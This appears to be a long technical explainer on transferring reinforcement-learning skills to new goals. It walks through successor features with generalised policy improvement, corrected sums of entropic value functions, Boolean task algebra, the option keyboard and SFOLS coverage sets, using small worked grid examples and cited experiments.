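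Two policies that never avoid anything can be combined into one that does. Suppose that food lies one cell to the robot's right and coffee two cells to its right, and ignore everything after the coffee. With γ = 0.9, the coffee-seeking policy's list for going right is (0.9, 1), because the robot reaches the coffee on the second move and the food on the first. Under the new weights, this scores −0.1. If the robot goes up first, and the coffee-seeking policy happens to follow the upper row before coming down, the robot reaches the coffee on the fourth move without touching the food. That list is (0.73, 0), which scores 0.73, so the robot goes up.

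The coffee-seeking policy's reward doesn't depend on food, but its successor features still record how much food it would run into, which is enough for the robot to steer round the food. If the policy always came straight back down after the first step of the detour and crossed the food, the detour would look no better than the direct route. GPI can use a safe path only if one of the stored policies would follow it after the first step.

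With no training on the new task, the combined policy performed about as well as Q-learning did after some 60,000 moves, and reached more than 70% of the performance that Q-learning achieved after a million. Barreto and colleagues averaged these results over 100 runs. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the short-sightedness seen in the two-door example, since every score is calculated as if the robot will stop seeking food after its next move. Errors in the networks will account for some of it too.

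Training the two stored policies also took a million moves in total, as many as Q-learning used to reach its final level on this one task. Someone with a single goal, known in advance, would do better to train for it directly. If the combined policy saves 60,000 moves per goal, it makes up for the advance training after about 17 goals, provided the owner is happy with that level of performance. The owner gains speed in any case, because the robot responds to a new command on its next move.

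### Other weights, other stored policies

A result for one weight vector is weak evidence about the others, so Barreto and colleagues repeated the test with 19 evenly spread vectors. At one end of the range the agent only had to avoid food, in the middle it had to seek both food and coffee, and at the other end it only had to avoid coffee. They left out the cases where both weights are negative, in which the agent only has to avoid both kinds of object.

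Barreto and colleagues report in the DeepMind article that the same two policies gave usable behaviour over the whole range. A low total reward does not necessarily mean that the agent did badly, because no behaviour can earn more than zero when the only non-zero weight is negative. The fair comparison is with an agent trained for the same weights.

They made that comparison for three stores of policies. One held the coffee-seeker and the food-seeker, another held two policies that each sought one kind of object while avoiding the other, and the third held a single policy that sought both. With some stores, the combined policy matched, for some weights, the best result Q-learning achieved when it learned each task separately. This is better than the 70% for "coffee but no food", so the figure for one command can't be assumed to apply to the others.

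In one respect, the choice of stored policies matters more than the choice of features, because poor policies can limit the agent even when the features can express the new task. Barreto and colleagues give an extreme example in the 2018 paper. Suppose the agent trains only on tasks in which every object has a negative reward. The training rewards can still be combined to express any preference over the objects, because a negative weight reverses the sign. But the best policy in all of these tasks is to stand still. In the grid, a robot that stored only that policy would respond to a coffee in the next cell but to nothing farther away, since each score is the value of moving once and then stopping.

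Missing features did less damage in the same paper's tests. Barreto and colleagues trained the agent on tasks in which the third and fourth types of object always had equal rewards, so no choice of weights could give the two different rewards. They then tested it on tasks in which those rewards differed. Performance dropped on some of these tasks, but generally not by much.

In the grid, Barreto and colleagues also started with a single policy, which sought food and avoided coffee, and added four others one at a time. Results tended to improve across the range of weights as the store grew. The theorem makes this improvement likely but does not guarantee it, although the 2016 paper says that combining all the stored policies does at least as well as combining any subset. Adding a policy can raise the guaranteed minimum performance but cannot lower it, whereas actual performance may already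 be above that minimum and can drop.

Adding a third door to the two-door example shows how storing another policy can lower the reward the robot collects. With two doors and weights of (0.7, 0.3), the robot goes left for item 1, scored at 0.7, and ends up with item 3, worth 0.8. Behind the third door, it can take one of three items, with features (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0.75, 0.75). The two stored policies would take the first or the second of these, so the third door scores only 0.63 and the robot still goes left. If we then store a third policy, which would take the balanced item behind the third door but item 1 in the left room, the third door's score rises to 0.75 and the robot goes there instead. The guaranteed minimum rises from 0.7 to 0.75, but the reward the robot collects falls from 0.8 to 0.75.

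## Adding value functions and combining goals by logic

GPI needs to know how much food the coffee-seeking policy would pick up, and how much coffee the food-seeking one would. An agent that learned the two tasks separately may know only the best achievable value of each action for each task. The obvious shortcut is to multiply these values by the new weights and add them:

Q_sum(s, a) = w₁Q₁*(s, a) + w₂Q₂*(s, a)

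The star marks the value under the best policy for that task. In the two-door example with weights of (0.5, 0.5) and only items 1 and 2 in the left room, the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 for the left door and 0.6 for the right door, so the robot goes left, where it can get only 0.5. The sum is too high for the left door because each value assumes a different later choice, as with the coffee and the meal earlier.

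If no weight is negative, the sum is never too low, because each term assumes the best possible future for its own task. GPI's scores can be too low but never too high. The sum therefore sometimes leads to better choices. With item 3 added to the left room, the sum for the left door is still 1, so the robot goes in and takes item 3, worth 0.8. Under GPI, the robot went right and got 0.6.

Negative weights cause a different error. Suppose the left room holds a coffee and a portion of food, each worth 1, and the robot may take only one of them. The right room holds only a smaller portion of food, worth 0.6. With weights of −1 for coffee and 1 for food, the sum is 0 for the left door and 0.6 for the right, so the robot goes right, although it could have scored 1 by taking the food on the left. The sum subtracts the value of the coffee even though the robot would not take it. Successor features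 avoid this mistake, since the food-seeking policy's list for the left door is (0, 1), which gives a score of 1.

### Adding the values of partly random policies

Two skills are easier to combine if each leaves several actions open. *Entropy-regularised* learning encourages this by adding a number α times the policy's entropy to the reward. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. The best policy then picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). If going left is worth 1, going right is worth 0.6 and α is 0.4, the agent goes left 73% of the time. As α approaches zero, it almost always goes left.

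Adding the values of two such policies has the same effect as multiplying their action probabilities, a method also used in work on language models. Actions that are likely under both policies stay likely, and actions that are unlikely under either become rare.

Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, proved that the error depends on how much the two policies disagree. They measured disagreement in a state by the Rényi divergence of order ½:

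D = −2 log Σₐ √(π₁(a)π₂(a))

If one policy goes left 60% of the time and the other 40%, D is about 0.04. If the figures are 90% and 10%, D is about 1.02, and if the policies never choose the same action, D is infinite. For equal weights and α = 1, the averaged values exceed the true optimal values by at most C, where

C(s, a) = γE[D(s′) + max_b C(s′, b)]

C is the total future disagreement between the policies along the path where they disagree most. A second theorem similarly bounds the loss from acting on the averaged values. Haarnoja and colleagues think their bound is probably quite loose.

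In one test, a simulated arm pushed a cylinder across a table. One policy had learned to push it to a given horizontal position and another to a given vertical position. The combined policy pushed it toward the point that satisfied both. Across three such targets, the cylinder ended an average of 0.09 to 0.15 away. With policies trained directly on the combined goals, it ended 0.11 to 0.18 away, but the results varied too much for this difference to be meaningful. With a deterministic method, for which the bound is infinite, it ended 0.09 to 0.19 away. Combining policies may therefore still work when they disagree too much for the bound to guarantee it.

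They also trained a real robot arm to stack Lego blocks and, separately, to avoid an obstacle. With the obstacle in place, the stacking policy hit it in all ten trials and still stacked the blocks in three. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten. This was a favourable case because the avoidance policy had also been rewarded for moving towards the target block, so both policies already moved the arm towards the same place. The method needed no new data, but Haarnoja and colleagues had to train another network to choose actions from the combined values before they could use the combined policy.

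### Correcting the sum

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, showed that an agent can learn the exact error and subtract it. For a weight b on one task and 1 − b on the other, the optimal value is

Q_b* = bQ₁* + (1 − b)Q₂* − C_b

Here C_b comes from the future divergence between the two policies at that weighting. With equal weights and a negligible entropy bonus, the correction for the left door would be 0.5 if the room holds only items 1 and 2, and 0.2 if it also holds item 3. Subtracting the correction gives the right choice in both cases. The agent can learn C_b from the experience it gathered on the original tasks, without practising the new one.

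The correction requires learning an extra function for every pair of policies, over all values of b, so ten policies need 45 extra functions. Combining more than two tasks at once makes the correction much harder to estimate. The theorem also covers only non-negative weights that add up to 1, whereas GPI accepts any weights and any number of policies. But unlike successor features, the correction doesn't require the agent to observe every task's reward during training.

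Hunt and colleagues compared the methods on an 8 × 8 grid. When one task rewarded going left and the other going right, GPI did well, but a robot following the sum did not settle on a direction. When the tasks rewarded going left and going up, the sum did well because the robot could do both at once, and GPI did so only some of the time. In the third pair, which resembled the two-door example with item 3, each task had its own reward in one corner, and both shared a smaller reward in another corner. The sum and GPI both did badly there. The corrected sum found the best policy in all three cases.

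They then built harder versions of the third pair, with rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) in different places. With a simulated five-joint arm, the plain sum and GPI mostly reached for one of the first two targets, while the corrected sum reached for the third, which is the best choice under equal weights. With an ant-like robot, GPI and the corrected sum almost always found the third target, but the plain sum did not. GPI's results depended noticeably on α. Hunt and colleagues chose these tasks because they are difficult to combine, so the results are weak evidence of how often the plain sum fails in ordinary use.

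To reduce training, the agent can learn the correction only for b = ½ and multiply it by 4b(1 − b) for other values of b. This factor is 0.36 when b = 0.9. The shortcut did almost as well as the full correction in every continuous test except the simplest, a single moving point. It did well there too once the agent used GPI's score as a minimum. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the correction to other ways of combining rewards, but the agent still has to learn it.

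### A comparison on a four-legged robot

In *The Option Keyboard*, Barreto and colleagues compared GPI with the plain sum on a simulated four-legged robot with eight controllable joints. The robot had to reach a target that moved each time. It had learned to walk in three directions, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and a second learning program chose weights to send it in other directions.

The program reached more targets with GPI than with the sum, whether the walking skills came from ordinary or entropy-regularised learning. This was true even though the experimenters tried six values of α and kept the one that worked best for the sum. They also let the robot walk for 60 simulated seconds for each of 10,000 random combinations of starting state and command. GPI generally took it farther in the intended direction than the sum did.

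The comparison favours GPI in one respect, because GPI used estimates of how far each skill would carry the robot along both axes of the arena, while the sum used only each skill's value for its own direction. The weights for the sum also ranged from −1 to 1, and its scores can be too low when weights are negative. The result is good evidence for evaluating every skill on every feature when those features are available. It is weaker evidence about the sum with non-negative weights and compatible skills, where Hunt and colleagues found that it did well.

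In continuous control, an agent also can't score every possible setting of its motors. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control with Successor Feature-Based Concurrent Composition* (Liu and Ahmad, 2023) avoids training a new network for each command by multiplying the policies themselves. If each policy is a bell curve over motor settings, the product is another bell curve, which the agent can compute immediately. The product can be a poor compromise, though. If two curves with equal weights and widths are centred on −1 and 1, their product is centred on 0, so a robot with one skill for going left and one for going right may stand still. For GPI, the agent scores only the actions its stored policies propose.

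Liu and Ahmad report that their agent matched a standard single-task algorithm on individual tasks and transferred to new ones. They also say that averaging the stored policies' values on the new task overestimates the optimal value. An average of exact values cannot do this, because no policy's value exceeds the optimal value.

### When the combination is exact

In 2009 Emanuel Todorov proved that values can be combined exactly in linearly solvable problems, provided the tasks share their dynamics and differ only in the reward for the final state. His framework also required known dynamics and a table of all states. *Will it Blend?* (van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to entropy-regularised agents that learn from experience, provided the dynamics are deterministic.

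The proof replaces each value Q by exp(Q/α). Under these assumptions, the Bellman equation becomes linear, so a weighted sum of two solutions is also a solution. Converting back gives

Q = α log(w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α))

with positive weights that add up to 1. The reward at the end of the run has to follow the same formula. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) explains why: at a final state the value is simply the reward, so any exact rule for values must match the rule for rewards there.

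This formula is a soft version of "or". As α shrinks, the result approaches the larger of the two values, and the weights stop mattering. Suppose a goal is worth 1 in the first task and 0 in the second. With α = 0.1, its combined value is 0.93 if the first weight is 0.5 and 0.77 if the first weight is 0.1. With α = 0.01, these values become 0.993 and 0.977. An operator can therefore tell a nearly deterministic agent, which has a small α, to fetch either coffee or food, but can hardly use the weights to express a preference between them.

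### "Blue and not square"

*A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) added "and" and "not". Ordinary value functions are not enough for these operations, because they describe only the most attractive goal. If the nearest blue object is a circle and the nearest square is beige, neither task's value function need contain information about a blue square farther away. The paper's agent therefore learns an *extended* value for every goal, which is the value of taking an action and then ending the run at that goal. A large penalty for ending anywhere else makes the agent learn a route to each goal.

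Two reference tasks complete the method. In the universal task, U, every goal earns the high reward, and in the empty task, ∅, every goal earns the low one. The agent combines extended values goal by goal:

- A or B: max(Q_A, Q_B)
- A and B: min(Q_A, Q_B)
- not A: Q_U + Q_∅ − Q_A

Suppose that a robot has learned "collect something blue" and "collect a square", and the operator asks for "blue and not square". Each move costs 0.1, and picking up an object ends the run with a reward of 2 if it is a right one and −0.1 if it is a wrong one. The values of the best first move are:

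| Object | Moves away | Blue | Square | Not square | Blue and not square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Beige square | 3 | −0.4 | 1.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Beige circle | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Blue circle | 5 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The robot picks the highest number in the last column and fetches the blue circle, although it is the farthest object.

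If someone removes the blue circle, the highest remaining value is −0.3, and the robot fetches the blue square, which the command excludes. Every further move carries a penalty of 0.1, so ending the run with the wrong object gives a higher total reward than wandering forever. An operator who wants the robot to do nothing in that case must include doing nothing among the goals.

"Not" also applies only to how the run ends. The robot may walk over a square on its way to the circle, as long as it doesn't pick the square up. By contrast, a negative weight on a reward feature can make an agent avoid food along its whole path. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the Boolean algebra as powerful but designed for problems of reaching a goal by the shortest path.

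The proof requires that all tasks have the same deterministic dynamics, use no discounting, and differ only in the rewards at the goals. For the full algebra, each goal must also earn one of two rewards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that choosing the best goal in this way is equivalent to GPI with one stored policy per goal. GPI is exact here because each run ends at a single goal, so the best behaviour for any set of goals is the best route to one of them, which the agent has already stored.

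In a grid of four rooms, an agent that had learned "reach a top room" and "reach a left room" could carry out all 16 commands, one for each possible set of rooms. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also trained an agent to collect blue objects and to collect squares, using images from a video game. Without further training, it then collected blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both. Learning extended values takes more experience at the start than learning ordinary ones.

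Every entry in the table above is the object's value in either the universal task or the empty task. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that this always holds under the two-reward assumption. The agent therefore needs only these two extended value functions, however many goals there are. The operator's logical command is in effect a list of acceptable goals. The agent works out which goals these are, copies their values from the universal task and copies the rest from the empty task. In the video game, this reached near-optimal performance with less total training, and learning extra tasks did not improve the final result.

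### When chance plays a part

The proof fails when the dynamics are random. Suppose that one button gives coffee or food with equal probability, a second gives coffee with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, and a third does the same for food. The second button is best for coffee alone, and the third is best for food alone. The first is best for "coffee or food", because it always succeeds. But taking the larger of each button's coffee and food values gives the first button 0.5 and the other two 0.6, so the agent presses one of those two.

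Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in the worst case every set of goals has a different best action. With 16 goals there are 65,535 non-empty sets, so no small store of policies can be enough. How much this matters in practice depends on how random the environment is. In a grid of 16 rooms, they made the robot slip in a random direction on up to half of its moves and retrained the values for each slip rate. With little slipping, both the original algebra and their shortcut stayed close to the optimum, which agrees with earlier tests by Nangue Tasse and colleagues. With more slipping, both fell below the optimum, the original algebra by more. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suspect that errors accumulate as the original algebra combines estimated values. The shortcut had no such advantage in the video game, where the commands were simpler.

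Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, allow for chance and for rewards at any step, but they prove limits on the combined values instead of finding them exactly. The true value of "A or B" is at least the larger of the two stored values, and the true value of "A and B" is at most the smaller. For a weighted sum of rewards with no negative weights, the true value is at most the same weighted sum of the stored values. These limits need no further training, but the opposite limits do, because the agent has to learn the size of the gap as a separate value function. Adamczyk and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss from acting on the combined values, and use the limits on value to speed up later learning by cutting off estimates that fall outside them.

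An agent with successor features can get both limits for a weighted sum of rewards without that extra learning, since GPI's score is a lower limit. In the two-door example with item 3, if the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the left door is worth at least the larger weight and at most 1, while the right door is worth exactly 0.6. With weights of (0.9, 0.1), the left door is certainly better. With (0.5, 0.5), the left door is worth between 0.5 and 1, so the agent can't tell which door to choose. The limits leave the choice open only when the first weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, the same range in which GPI sent the robot through the wrong door. The agent could report this uncertainty to the operator before moving, though errors in its learned values would widen the range.

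## The option keyboard: playing combinations of skills

In the two-door example with item 3, the robot goes wrong because it applies the owner's weights, (0.5, 0.5), from start to finish. With these weights, going right scores 0.6 at the doors and going left scores 0.5. If the robot receives the weights (1, 0) there instead, going left scores 1 and going right 0.6, so it goes left. If the weights change to (0.5, 0.5) once it is inside, item 3 scores 0.8 and the other two items 0.5 each, so the robot takes item 3.

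The owner's goal was (0.5, 0.5) all along. The weights (1, 0) were only a way of getting the robot through the left door, and anyone who read them as the owner's wishes would have been mistaken. (Keeping the weights at (0.7, 0.3) throughout would also have led to item 3, but those aren't the owner's weights either.)

The option keyboard takes a series of commands. Each command is a weight vector that starts a behaviour, and another command can follow when that behaviour ends. In the piano analogy, the stored skills are the keys and the weighted combinations are the chords. Barreto and colleagues point out that using generalised policy improvement (GPI) with fixed weights is like playing a single chord forever.

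### Skills with an end

An *option* consists of a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow, and a rule for stopping. A single action is an option that lasts one move, and an ordinary policy is an option that never stops. The policy and the stopping rule may depend on everything that has happened since the option started, called its history, h. For example, the stopping rule for "walk for eight steps" depends on how many steps the agent has taken since the option started.

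Adding cumulants says what a combined skill should achieve, but not when it should stop. Barreto and colleagues fill this gap by giving the agent one extra action, "terminate", written τ, which ends the option immediately. An *extended cumulant*, e, assigns a number to τ as well as to the ordinary actions. This number is the termination bonus, and the agent stops when

e(h, τ) > max_{a≠τ} Q_e(h, a)

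In words, it stops when the bonus is greater than the most it can expect from carrying on.

In the corridor, suppose there is a cumulant of 1 for food and a termination bonus of 0.7 everywhere. From cell 0, the food is worth 0.73, so the robot sets off. From cell −1, it is worth only 0.66, so the robot would terminate immediately and the option can't start there. With a bonus of 0.85, the option could start only from cells 2 and 3. The bonus therefore determines both where the option can start and when it ends.

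Barreto and colleagues prove that an extended cumulant can encode every deterministic option, meaning one whose actions and stopping points involve no chance. The proof extends the earlier trick for policies by also giving a reward of 0 for stopping on time and −1 for stopping too early or too late. The agent can then reach a total of 0 only by carrying out the option exactly. Any other negative number would work in place of −1, so each option has infinitely many encodings. Conversely, every extended cumulant defines at least one deterministic option. An option that stops with a 10% chance on each move has no encoding of this kind.

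The proposition guarantees that an encoding exists, but not that combining it with others will be useful. The cumulants in the proof specify actions, so adding two of them can reproduce the failed grasp. In their experiments, Barreto and colleagues instead used cumulants that describe outcomes, such as nutrients eaten or distance travelled.

The weights also multiply the part of the cumulant that makes an option stop, which can cause trouble. In these experiments, each cumulant subtracts 1 for every move the agent makes after it should have stopped. Taken literally, the formula implies that weights of (1, 1) on two such cumulants double the penalty, weights of (1, −1) cancel it, and weights of (−1, −1) turn it into a reward for continuing. A designer could avoid this by giving the penalty its own feature with a fixed weight.

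### From a command to a behaviour

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. In advance, the agent learns one option for each of d cumulants. It also learns the value of every option under every cumulant, which takes d² value functions.
2. The keyboard receives a weight vector w.
3. On every move, the keyboard applies GPE and GPI to the stored options, and the terminate action competes with the ordinary ones.
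4. When "terminate" wins, the option ends. The keyboard reports the new state and the discounted reward collected on the way, and is ready for another w.

The agent can learn all d² value functions from the same experience. It follows one option for a while, switches to another at random, and after every move updates the values of all the options, including those it isn't following.

The weights in step 2 can come from a person or from a *meta-policy*, a learned rule that picks a weight vector in each state (Barreto and colleagues call it the player). The meta-policy treats weight vectors as its actions and can learn by ordinary Q-learning which one earns the most reward in each state. It learns from the real task's reward, which need not be a weighted sum of the cumulants. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) notes that a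 meta-policy that always picks the task's own weights is equivalent to plain GPI, and that a meta-policy is often easier to learn than a policy over the original actions, because the same weight vector can stay in use for many moves.

### Eating the right amount

Barreto and colleagues tested the keyboard in a "foraging world", a 12 × 12 grid in which the agent has to manage its stocks of two nutrients. One food contains a unit of the first nutrient, another a unit of the second, and a third a unit of each. Both stocks fall by 0.05 on every move.

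The reward for eating depends on the stocks. In one version, the first nutrient earned a reward of 1 per unit when its stock was 10 or less, and −1 per unit above that. No fixed weight on the nutrient can represent this reward, because its sign changes as the agent eats.

The keyboard had one option for each of the two nutrients, and therefore four value functions. The meta-policy chose among eight weight vectors, which were all the pairs of values from −1, 0 and 1 except (0, 0). Barreto and colleagues compared this agent with one that could choose only between the two original options, and with one that used Q-learning on the four ordinary moves. They used the same keyboard for six versions of the reward, and the agent with eight weight vectors generally matched or beat the other two.

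In the most informative version, both nutrients became harmful beyond a certain level. The agent with only the two original options did very badly because both options end in eating something, so it soon had too much of both nutrients and could not stop. Adding one command with a negative weight improved its results considerably, while adding (1, 1) did not help. The keyboard could thus combine two options that always end in eating into behavior that holds back from it. But ordinary Q-learning, which learns from scratch, did about as well in this version, so the keyboard had an advantage only over the uncombined options.

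When both nutrients were always good, the keyboard agent learned very quickly, but Q-learning eventually caught up. Barreto and colleagues point out that Q-learning might even have overtaken it, because the combined option for (1, 1) may not be the best behaviour. The meta-policy also learned more slowly with all eight commands than with a few well-chosen ones, but the designer didn't have to know in advance which commands would be useful.

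### Walking in a direction nobody trained

The four-legged robot, also used to compare GPI with adding value functions, had learned to walk in the directions 0°, 120° and 240°. Each option lasted eight steps, and its cumulant was the robot's speed in the chosen direction. Every direction is a weighted sum of movement along the arena's two axes, so each option needed only two value functions, or six in all. The weight vector is the direction the robot should go.

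A command to walk at 60° is w = (0.5, 0.87). Each metre the robot walks at 0° or 120° takes it half a metre in the commanded direction, so alternating between the two would move it the right way at half speed. The keyboard can do better because it compares individual leg movements, choosing on each step among 50 sampled settings of the eight joints, including some that neither walk would use. Even where alternating would be good enough, with the keyboard the meta-policy doesn't have to send a new command every time the best option changes.

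Barreto and colleagues sampled 100,000 commands to see how often the robot used this freedom. When a command was close to one of the three trained directions, the robot's movements mostly came from one of the original options. The farther a command was from all three directions, the more the robot relied on movements that matched none of those options.

The robot earned a reward of 1 for reaching the moving target and 0 for everything else. An agent that controlled the joints directly struggled, since it might need a long run of lucky movements to earn any reward. A meta-policy that chose among the three original options learned faster, even counting the time spent training them, and one that could choose combined directions did better still. With eight directions, the meta-policy took longer to learn than with four, but eventually steered more precisely.

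### What needs no learning and what does

Barreto and colleagues write in their DeepMind article that GPE and GPI allowed this robot to navigate in any direction after learning only three. That is true of the keyboard, which needs no training to carry out a new direction. But the robot needed further training to reach the targets. Barreto and colleagues first trained the keyboard for ten million steps and then trained a meta-policy to decide which direction to send and when.

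The guarantee from GPI is limited in the same way. A combined option earns at least as much as any stored option *under the weights in the command*, but GPI does not guarantee that a sequence of commands will accomplish the task. In the two-door example, the command (1, 0) guaranteed the robot 1 unit of the first feature if the command stayed in force. The robot got 0.8 because the command changed once the robot was inside. This was better for the owner, but the theorem did not guarantee that improvement.

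A trained meta-policy can also make up for weaknesses in the keyboard. Barreto and colleagues argue that if a walking option drifts off course, the next command can correct it, so having varied options matters more than having accurate ones. The good results with the robot therefore depend on the keyboard and meta-policy together, and don't show how well the same keyboard would work for someone who had not learned its faults.

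A person can take the meta-policy's place. Barreto and colleagues proposed a conference demonstration in which audience members would use musical keyboards to control simulated bodies, first joint by joint and then with chords. The option keyboard would not need retraining, but the players would have to learn what each chord does.

It isn't obvious why a meta-policy helps as much as it does. The usual explanation is that choosing among long behaviours makes it easier to plan far ahead. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation in NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. The meta-policy set the weights on five rewards: exploring the map, going back up a level, and gaining armour, food or experience. It also chose how long each command lasted, from one move to 128. Unlike the option keyboard, the agent learned to carry out the commands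 while the meta-policy learned to send them, using a single network that takes the weights as an input.

The agent learned more slowly than the others at first, overtook them after about five billion moves, and finished ahead after 40 billion. It found one hard-to-reach branch of the dungeon about twice as often as the next best agent. Making the meta-policy more or less far-sighted hardly changed the agent's results, and even a short-sighted version did better than a far-sighted agent without a meta-policy. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the gains come from better exploration rather than from long-term reasoning.

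They also suggest viewing the meta-policy as a way to tune the weights automatically and readjust them throughout the game. For comparison, they gave an ordinary agent the same rewards with fixed weights, but it was impractical to try all 81 combinations of settings. Some of the meta-policy's advantage may therefore come from finding better weights rather than from changing them during play.

### Doing without hand-made skills

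People chose the cumulants for both the foraging world and the robot's arena. In *The Laplacian Keyboard*, Chandrasekar and Machado (2026) call this reliance on manually specified features a key limitation of the method. Their own version, described in a later section, learns its features from data without rewards.

It builds on an idea that Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, combined with the option keyboard. Their agent first moves about at random and learns Dayan's successor representation as a table, with one row per state. The eigenvectors of this table are patterns that assign a number to every state. In an empty room, for example, a pattern may rise gradually from one corner to the opposite one. The agent turns each pattern into a cumulant by rewarding every move with the change in this number:

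r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

Here e(s) is the pattern's number for state s. The resulting option, called an *eigenoption*, leads the agent toward states with higher numbers and stops when it can reach none higher. Reversing the sign of every number gives a second option, which leads the other way.

In an open room of 10 × 10 cells, the first ten eigenoptions ended in only 16 different cells. When the keyboard combined them, the resulting options ended in 96 of the 100 cells. Combining the first four in pairs produced options for going up, down, left and right, although the agent had been given no information about these directions.

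Machado and colleagues then measured how long an agent that chooses at random takes to get from one place to another. Without combining eigenoptions, the agent needed ten of them in the open room and twelve in a grid of four rooms to get around faster than an agent making random single moves. Combining them with weights of 0 and 1 reduced these numbers by 30% and 42%, respectively. When the weights could also be −1, four eigenoptions were enough in both grids.

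These figures count only the options the agent had to learn, not the many combinations, which is reasonable because the combinations need no further experience. Average travel time improved but the median did not, so the combinations probably helped most with journeys that had been unusually slow. With no task to solve and no trained meta-policy, the experiment is a clean test of combining skills without learning, though only in grids small enough to store a table of every state.

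A robot that sees the world through a camera cannot use such a table. In *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard*, Carvalho, Saraiva and colleagues (2023) had an agent learn both the features and the weight vector for each task from images. It trained on 32 tasks in a simulated playroom. In 8 of them it had to find an object, and in the other 24 it had to put one object near another. It received a reward only when it completed a task.

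Learning features and successor features together is unstable, because the totals the agent is trying to predict change as the features change. Carvalho and colleagues addressed this by having the network assign probabilities to a range of possible totals instead of predicting a single number. Two earlier methods that predicted single numbers learned to find objects but not to place them. When Carvalho and colleagues removed the probabilities from their own method, the agent still performed perfectly in training but failed badly when it had to choose among its stored behaviours by GPI, which shows that an agent can perform well on each skill without being able to combine them.

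The learned weight vectors were also close together, so a meta-policy that could choose any weights would have had trouble finding useful ones. Instead, the meta-policy switched each of the 32 training tasks on or off, and the agent used the sum of the weight vectors for the tasks that were on. As a side benefit, an operator could read such a command as a list of familiar tasks without knowing what any of the features measure.

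Carvalho and colleagues tested the agent on combinations of the training tasks, such as placing three objects next to three others, with a reward only at the end. When agents could practise on shorter combinations first, the keyboard agent needed over 100 million fewer frames of experience on the three-object task than two other methods that also transferred knowledge from the training tasks. All three performed about equally well after 500 million frames. Without that practice, one of those two methods failed, and the keyboard agent reached the level of the second over 200 million frames sooner. The keyboard thus helped the meta-policy learn faster, but the agent still needed a great deal of training on the new tasks.

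No method did well when there were four objects to place. Carvalho and colleagues suspect that the agent kept dropping objects, because it has to hold an object continuously and a single wrong action releases it. Their meta-policy also sent a new command on every step, so the agent did not use options in the strict sense. They suggest that sending commands less often might improve performance.

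## Which behaviours to train first, and what weights cannot ask for

Most of the agents described so far stored either skills their designers had picked by hand or whatever policies they had happened to learn. A designer with a limited training budget would want to know which few policies are enough to handle every command an operator might send.

A *convex coverage set* is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every allowed weight vector. The term comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents with several rewards at once. By convention, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Fixing the sum at 1 doesn't limit which behaviours can be requested, since doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the best behaviour unchanged. But without negative weights, a designer who wants to allow "coffee but no food" has to add a feature that counts each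 portion of food as −1.

In the two-door example with item 3, the coverage set has three policies, one for each item in the left room. Item 1 is best when the first weight is above 0.8, item 2 when it is below 0.2, and item 3 in between. The item on the right is not best under any weights, because item 3 has more of both features.

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, prove that GPI is optimal for every allowed weight vector if the agent has stored a coverage set. GPI does at least as well as the best stored policy, and a coverage set contains an optimal policy for each of those vectors. The result holds for the starting states used to build the set. A different mix of starting states can change which policies belong in it, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) points out.

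### Training where the possible gain is largest

An agent can't train on infinitely many weight vectors, so Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva propose an algorithm, SFOLS, that selects the ones worth training on. It starts with the extremes. In the two-door example, training on (1, 0) gives the policy for item 1, and training on (0, 1) gives the policy for item 2. If the first weight is w, these policies are worth w and 1 − w. Both are worth only 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5), where the better policy changes from one to the other. Such a point is called a *corner weight*.

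The agent's largest shortfall is always at a corner weight or an extreme weight. Between two neighbouring corner weights, the same stored policy is best throughout, so the best stored value follows a straight line. The best possible value is the highest of many straight lines, so it can only bend upwards. The gap between the two is therefore widest at one end of the interval.

To choose among the corners, SFOLS calculates the most that an undiscovered policy could earn at each. No policy can collect more than 1 of either feature, because the agent has already found the best policy for each. At (0.5, 0.5), an undiscovered policy could therefore be worth up to 1, which is 0.5 more than the stored policies. The agent trains there and finds item 3, worth 0.8. This creates new corners at (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), where the possible gain is only 0.12. Training at these corners finds nothing better,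 so the algorithm stops after five training runs with the complete set. A designer willing to lose up to 0.12 could have stopped after three.

Alegre and colleagues tested SFOLS on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine pays a penalty for every move and can end its run at any of ten treasures, which are worth more the farther away they are. The coverage set has ten policies, one per treasure. After training only three policies, the agent could reproduce all ten behaviours by GPI. When it had to pick one stored policy and follow it to the end, it needed 13 rounds of training. On a simulated robot arm with four targets, SFOLS solved the problem in five rounds, and competing methods had not matched its performance after three times as many.

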